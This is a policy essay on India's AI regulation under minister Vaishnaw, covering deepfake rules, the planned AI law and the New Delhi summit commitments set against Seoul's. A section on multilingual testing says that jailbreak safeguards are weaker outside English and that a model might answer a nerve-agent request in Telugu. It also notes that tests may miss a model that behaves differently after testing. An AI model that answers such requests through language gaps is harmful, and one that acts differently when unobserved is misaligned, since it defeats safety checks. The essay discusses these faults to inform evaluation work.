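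According to the same interview, the amendment cut the deadline for all content, not just AI-generated content, from 24 to 36 hours down to two or three. This gives platforms very little time to check whether an order is justified.

These rules are a fair example of the techno-legal approach, and they also show where it is incomplete. The three-hour deadline starts only when an authority or a court has identified the material. Somebody has to find it first, which is what the detectors are meant to do.

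Vaishnaw said less about children. Inshorts' *Vaishnaw calls for balance between AI innovation and regulation* (2026) reported on 19 February that he had stressed "ongoing discussions" about their access to social media. Three members of parliament have since proposed more specific measures, in bills for the session that began in July. Baijayant Panda's bill would require children under 13 to have a parent's permission to open a social media or gaming account. Kartikeya Sharma's would limit children's access at night, and Manish Tewari's would require platforms to design their services to reduce risks to children. None of the bills came from the government, and Nadkarni did not expect parliament to take any of them up.

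Technical tools matter here too, because a platform can't treat children differently until it knows which users are children. WhatsApp has reportedly begun asking some Indian users for their date of birth while it looks for ways to confirm age that protect privacy. The data protection law will soon require companies to get verifiable consent from parents, and WhatsApp is testing the date-of-birth request before that requirement takes effect.

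In his remarks on copyright, he said that training large models on books, films, journals and other published work raised questions about fair payment for creators. The government was looking for "techno-legal" solutions, according to Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Global Tech-Legal AI Framework* (2026). A payment scheme would presumably need both a technical record of which works a developer had used and a legal duty to keep that record and pay creators.

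A government committee finished its first working paper on AI and copyright in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. Hindustan Times reported in *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) that the committee had still not prepared it by October 2026.

On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency Asian News International a temporary order against OpenAI. It found, at this preliminary stage, that the fair dealing exception in copyright law covered OpenAI's storage of the agency's articles for training, and that the agency had not shown that ChatGPT substantially reproduced its reports. If the final judgment agrees, Indian creators will probably be paid for the use of their work in training only through new legislation or voluntary deals with AI companies.

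### How far existing law reaches

The case for waiting was that general laws already cover most of the harm people can do with AI. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a model writes the message. *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026), published in the government magazine New India Samachar a month after the summit, lists the Information Technology Act and the criminal code of 2023 among the laws that apply.

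Two courts and the Reserve Bank of India gave this argument some support during the summer by acting on AI risks without needing an AI statute. On 1 July the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of parliament, complained about deepfakes. On 5 August the Bombay High Court told platforms to take down AI-generated material that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing over an ethanol programme. The Reserve Bank gave banks until 30 June to assess their exposure to cyberattacks that use frontier AI.

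The consultancy EY approved of leaving such cases to the courts. It argued in *AI governance guidelines* that old legal principles are more resilient than new, unproven rules, though it admitted that this was a slow solution. Slowness may be acceptable when a lending model is biased, but it is a serious defect when the problem is a fake video, which does most of its damage in the first day or two. A student whose classmates circulate a fake nude image of her is also less likely to reach a High Court than prominent politicians like Chadha and Gadkari. The Bombay court itself asked why platforms had no effective way of dealing with clearly abusive material unless victims went to court.

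Judges may also find it hard to fill a gap in the law. Indian law gives "intermediaries", such as social networks, a safe harbour, which means they aren't liable for what their users post if they meet certain conditions. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it is unclear whether the company behind it is an intermediary. When Tewari asked the government, Jitin Prasada, MeitY's junior minister, replied that it depended on the service, what the AI system did and which provisions applied. A company deciding whether to launch a medical chatbot in India can't tell from that answer whether the safe harbour would cover it.

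The government's approach has not always been light. In early July, MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to explain why it should not face action under the safe-harbour provisions over its new optional usernames, and asked it to hold back the feature in India. Nadkarni reported questions about whether the ministry was using safe harbour to approve products before their launch. A well-drafted AI law might restrain officials by setting out what they can demand and when.

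### From "not at this stage" to a new law

The government had changed its mind about an AI law before. In April 2023 Vaishnaw told parliament in writing that the government was not considering one, Business Standard reported. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". Carnegie India (2024) wrote that the government had swung between a hands-off approach and a more interventionist one since 2022, which had caused some confusion. In December 2024 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that the government was "open to the idea" of an AI law but that such a law would need a lot of consensus, according to NDTV's *Government Open To New Law On AI Regulation*.

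A year later, the government was again not planning a separate AI law, at least for the moment. S. Krishnan, MeitY's senior civil servant, said in December 2025 that it would use existing laws on data protection and intellectual property (Singh, 2025, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*).

Vaishnaw changed his position again in an interview with the Press Trust of India in June 2026. He said the government had dealt with some problems under the Information Technology Act, but "there is a requirement for a new law" because parliament had passed the Act in 2000 and AI had changed conditions so much. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* adds that he was consulting the industry and wanted innovation to continue while citizens stayed safe. The news site Medianama called this a reversal of the ministry's position and of his own 2023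 reply, in a headline that survives in a repost by Azdhan (2026), *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY's own position*.

Calling the change a "reversal" is fair if the comparison is with 2023 or December 2025. It is less fair if the comparison is with what Vaishnaw argued at the summit, because saying that a law is not enough doesn't imply that no new law is needed. The reason he gave in June, the age of the Information Technology Act, is a good argument for replacing the Act. But it doesn't explain why he changed his mind after December 2025, when the Act was already old and the government was content to rely on it.

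Krishnan came closer to an explanation on 3 July, when he said that existing law had coped with the first concerns about AI, including deepfakes and AI's effects on work, but that "we may need to make a new law" as new threats emerged. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) also quoted him as saying that he and Vaishnaw had always intended to look at regulation when the time was right, and that "it appears that the time is getting right". On 9 July Krishnan said the ministry would begin talking to interested groups and drafting.

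### The consultation paper

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month that would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He said safety was the most important subject. The paper would also cover cybersecurity, psychological disorders, retraining and deepfakes, which he called a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society. Krishnan had listed deepfakes among the problems that existing law had handled adequately, so Vaishnaw was evidently less satisfied with the February rules than his civil servant had been.

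In the same speech he repeated that AI could not be regulated "by law alone" and that a solution had to be techno-legal. He added that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. These statements would fit a law that required companies to build and run the detectors and fined them if they didn't, or one that let companies choose their own methods and relied on them to do it well.

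He gave his most direct reason on 23 October, at a conference in New Delhi organised by the broadcaster NDTV. He said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that now called for legislation, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes, reporting on the same event, wrote that he did not say what had prompted the change, so he may have mentioned the threshold without explaining what had crossed it. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as industries that were adopting AI quickly, but set out no duties for them. He also urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, and he wanted human oversight throughout AI systems and their use. By then the consultation paper was due "in the coming weeks".

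He had promised the consultation paper within a month, but the deadline passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to these developments. As context, the article described worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* had reported that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

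The delay partly supports Vaishnaw's original point, because officials who write rules for AI have to keep revising them as the models improve. But it also means India must rely on the February rules, the voluntary guidelines and the courts for longer than he had planned. After the paper comes out, the ministry will still have to collect comments, draft a bill and get it through parliament, and Krishnan declined in July to say how long that would take.

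## How did he and the summit treat AI safety?

In February Vaishnaw mostly used "safety" to mean protecting people from harmful uses of AI, such as deepfakes. In the published accounts of his speeches and briefings, he doesn't mention AI escaping human control, helping someone build a weapon or causing a catastrophe. The summit's official results don't cover these risks either. The pledges he announced for AI companies concern usage statistics and language tests, and the declaration countries endorsed doesn't contain the word "safety".

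### What he meant by the word

At the Research Symposium on 18 February, he asked leading experts for concrete suggestions on making AI safe and ensuring that it does not "distort balance", as Open Magazine's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) paraphrases him. It isn't clear which balance he meant. The Asia Group's *India AI Impact Summit*, a consultancy's note from the same day, reports that he called for concrete measures to keep AI safe and trustworthy. Neither account mentions a specific danger. The closest thing to a response that week was the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which 15 research institutions launched to do safety research for developing countries, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026).

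In the welcome address the next day, he said the world must find collective solutions to AI's risks and put "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI". IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports the passage, which doesn't list the risks.

He was more specific at his closing press conference on 20 February, where he defended the new labelling rules by saying that people should be able to tell real content from synthetic. He said 12 institutes now work in India's AI safety network, whereas the IndiaAI Mission had planned one. He also said the summit had brought "responsible and ethical AI to the forefront" by involving 250,000 students, which earned a Guinness World Record, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The record is evidence of public interest,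 but not of the safety of AI models.

Researchers who study severe risks also worry that a model might give a novice real help in making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Another concern is that a system might pursue a goal in ways its developers can't stop, which they call loss of control. Modi came closer to this subject than Vaishnaw did. In his summit speech, according to the text from the Indian Prime Minister's Office, he described the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the world's resources to make them. He also asked AI platforms to open their safety rules to inspection.

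Indian government officials were therefore free to discuss loss of control. Vaishnaw probably didn't mention it mainly because his job that week was to present India as a good place to build and use AI. Without full transcripts, it is also possible that he mentioned it in passing and nobody reported it. By October he was calling safety the most important subject for the planned regulations, and he had added cybersecurity to his concerns.

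### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February, right after Macron's speech. According to the machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced "two significant commitments" but then counted four, of which the third and fourth only repeated parts of the second.

The first commitment is to publish statistics on how people use AI, based on data the companies have anonymised and aggregated. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) explains that companies can do this directly or through international collaborations. A company might report, for example, that a tenth of its Indian users' conversations in one quarter were about programming. Governments could then see which kinds of work were changing and plan training accordingly.

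The second is to improve tests of how well AI works across languages, cultures and practical uses. The companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, expertise and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for under-represented languages. IANS noted that the companies can still choose their own tools and methods, so one company's results may be hard to compare with another's.

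The Asia Group names 11 signatories. Seven are global companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are Indian: BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket. Carnegie India's researchers count 13, and Vaishnaw called 12 people to the stage, so the published list is probably incomplete.

The usage data is due by the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. Companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of G7 talks. The commitments carry no penalties, and Vaishnaw named nobody to check whether companies keep them.

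Companies made the pledges on usage data and multilingual models, though some accounts treat them as something nations agreed to. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, for example, credits the New Delhi Declaration with the emphasis on these two subjects, but the declaration mentions neither.

### The comparison with Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies had signed a very different set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the total later reached 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

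The central idea at Seoul was the risk threshold, a level of danger that a company decides in advance it will not accept. For example, a developer might set its threshold at a model that would let a biology student produce a dangerous virus. It must then test its models for that ability. It has promised not to develop or release a model if its safeguards can't bring the risk below the threshold.

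| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | How people use AI, and how well it works in their languages |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| Holding back a model | Required if the risk stays above the threshold | No such promise |
| Publication | A safety framework, before the Paris summit of February 2025 | Usage statistics, before the Geneva summit of 2027 |
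| Role of outsiders | Companies explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risk | Companies work with governments and local groups on tests |
| Security | Protect the weights (learned parameters) of unreleased models from theft | Nothing |
| Penalties | None | None |

The rows on publication and security are based on Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The outsiders are governments, civil society, academics and the public, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

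A company could keep both New Delhi promises and still release a model it knew to be dangerous. All seven global companies on The Asia Group's list had signed at Seoul, and the new pledges added to those commitments without replacing them. The four Indian companies had not signed at Seoul, and the New Delhi text doesn't commit them to setting thresholds. This matters little while their models are well behind the frontier, but it will matter more if BharatGen builds the trillion-parameter models that the government says it is planning.

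The Seoul promises are weak in their own way, since each company chooses its own threshold and then judges whether it has crossed it.

### How a language test can serve safety

A chatbot might refuse to help make a nerve agent when asked in English but answer the same request in Telugu, a language with more than 80 million speakers in India, because its safety training included few Telugu examples. Keeping the second New Delhi commitment gives a company a chance of finding this fault, which it would miss if it tested only in English.

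The fault is realistic. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. ("CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The brief describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. In that exercise, safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) were consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

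Developers often save time by having one AI model grade another's answers. In the same exercise, these automated grades differed from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A company could therefore test its chatbot in Telugu, grade the answers automatically and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Finding a failure also doesn't show where it comes from. A chatbot usually combines a model with separate filters that screen questions and answers. If a filter can't recognise a dangerous request in Telugu, retraining the model may be the wrong fix. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

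Translating an English test has limits too. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most of the West. A health test written for American users and translated into Hindi might contain no questions about it. A chatbot could pass that test and still give dangerous advice to an Indian patient with a persistent cough. Vaishnaw's version of safety covers this kind of harm, and local testing is a good way to find it.

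The second commitment, however, omits much that matters for the most severe risks. It concerns how well AI works in different languages, and companies could satisfy it by testing translation or farming advice without ever trying a dangerous request. It sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. A model that helped with weapons equally well in every language would show no gap between languages. Such tests are also not designed to catch a model that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards.

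### What the companies have published since

By early December 2026, no signatory appears to have published usage statistics or language tests expressly under the commitments. This does not violate the commitments, because the usage data is not due for months. The first commitment, on usage data, may require little new work from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has published regular analyses of how people use its Claude models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025.

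The Frontier Model Forum's brief seems to be the only follow-up that mentions the commitments by name. The forum's members include several signatories. The brief applies the idea of multilingual testing to weapons and cyberattacks, which the commitments don't mention. It gives advice on designing tests but no results for any company's models.

Other work fits the second commitment but was not presented as part of it. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced tests of locally relevant AI uses with three organisations in India: Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a set of tests called Samiksha with help from community health workers, who explained what words people use for their symptoms and how long they want answers to be.

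Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the commitment but warned that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They want independent researchers to do some of the testing. They also want companies to publish detailed results and tell the communities who helped them what has improved. The commitments guarantee none of this, though the Hiroshima framework might provide some of the information. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs the framework, accepts reports at any time but set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next review, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

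### The declaration

The Bletchley declaration referred to AI safety 15 times, Seoul's 14 times, Paris's six times and New Delhi's not at all, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection. The New Delhi text also omits the words "risk" and "harm".

The declaration instead has a short section on "Secure and Trusted AI", which the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives in full. The participants recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. Safety is broader than security, which usually means protecting a system from attackers. For example, a chatbot that recommends a fatal dose of medicine is unsafe even if nobody has hacked it.

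The change of wording looks deliberate. The working group behind this section was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and Singh and colleagues report that it proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration replaced "Safe" with "Secure" and renamed the collection the "Trusted AI Commons". One likely reason is that India wanted the United States to sign. The American government had refused to endorse the Paris statement and had since dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute, as Britain had done. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because Britain had rejected the Paris text partly for doing too little about national security, and the New Delhi text hardly does more.

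CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative* (2026) describes the declaration as voluntary, and it has no legal force. In it, governments mostly "take note" of other voluntary projects. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

On 20 February Vaishnaw told reporters that more than 70 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration and that he expected more than 80. The first official total, the next day, was 86 countries and two international organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. By 24 February the total was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest figure is 92, from Carnegie India on 30 April. One of its essays gives this as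 the total for countries and organisations together, and another as the number of countries alone. The combined total is more likely, since it requires only one new member after 24 February.

The text had much wider support than the Paris statement, and Vaishnaw had reason to be pleased. Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States all endorsed it within days, but this was possible partly because it committed them to so little.

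### Did "impact" push out safety?

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these reached the official outcome. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) also observed that safety was not a core theme, unlike at Bletchley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about loss of control, was more positive. He thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

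Brakel's complaint is accurate about the documents, but it is less certain that India could have secured a stronger text. The Paris statement kept six references to safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. In New Delhi, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright. India could perhaps have had a firmer declaration with fewer signatures, but it chose to have more countries sign. That choice doesn't explain the companies' pledges. The global signatories had already accepted risk thresholds at Seoul, so asking them to report on those thresholds would have been a modest request.

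Singh and colleagues defend the change of emphasis. They write that earlier summits dealt mainly with how to develop and govern frontier models safely, although Paris had begun to broaden the agenda. In their view, getting AI's benefits to ordinary people is a legitimate basis for international cooperation and need not wait until safety is settled. Vaishnaw made a similar case when he said the commitments put India at the forefront of "a global south-led perspective on AI governance". Carnegie India isn't a neutral judge, as it was a partner of one of the summit's working groups. But the argument has force, because a threshold for biological weapons does nothing to make AI useful to a farmer whose language no chatbot handles well.

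The summit's record on access supports this defence. Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed a charter on sharing AI resources, and the summit launched the Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy. Both are voluntary, and the Commons depends on someone keeping it up to date.

The defence is much weaker on present harms. The declaration doesn't mention deepfakes, bias, surveillance or children's safety. The Commons collects successes, and Carnegie India's own researchers suggest adding projects that failed or hurt people, which would better help officials decide what to avoid. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a statement by Amnesty International, which is mainly concerned with present harms, calling the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". India's strongest measures against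 present harms, such as the three-hour takedown rule, came from domestic law.

Severe risks concern poorer countries too. Another essay in the Carnegie India collection cites a warning from scholars at Carnegie India's parent organisation that India could suffer AI's harms while gaining few of its benefits, and could face adversaries armed with frontier AI. An attack on India's power grid or payment system would affect the same people Vaishnaw wants AI to benefit.
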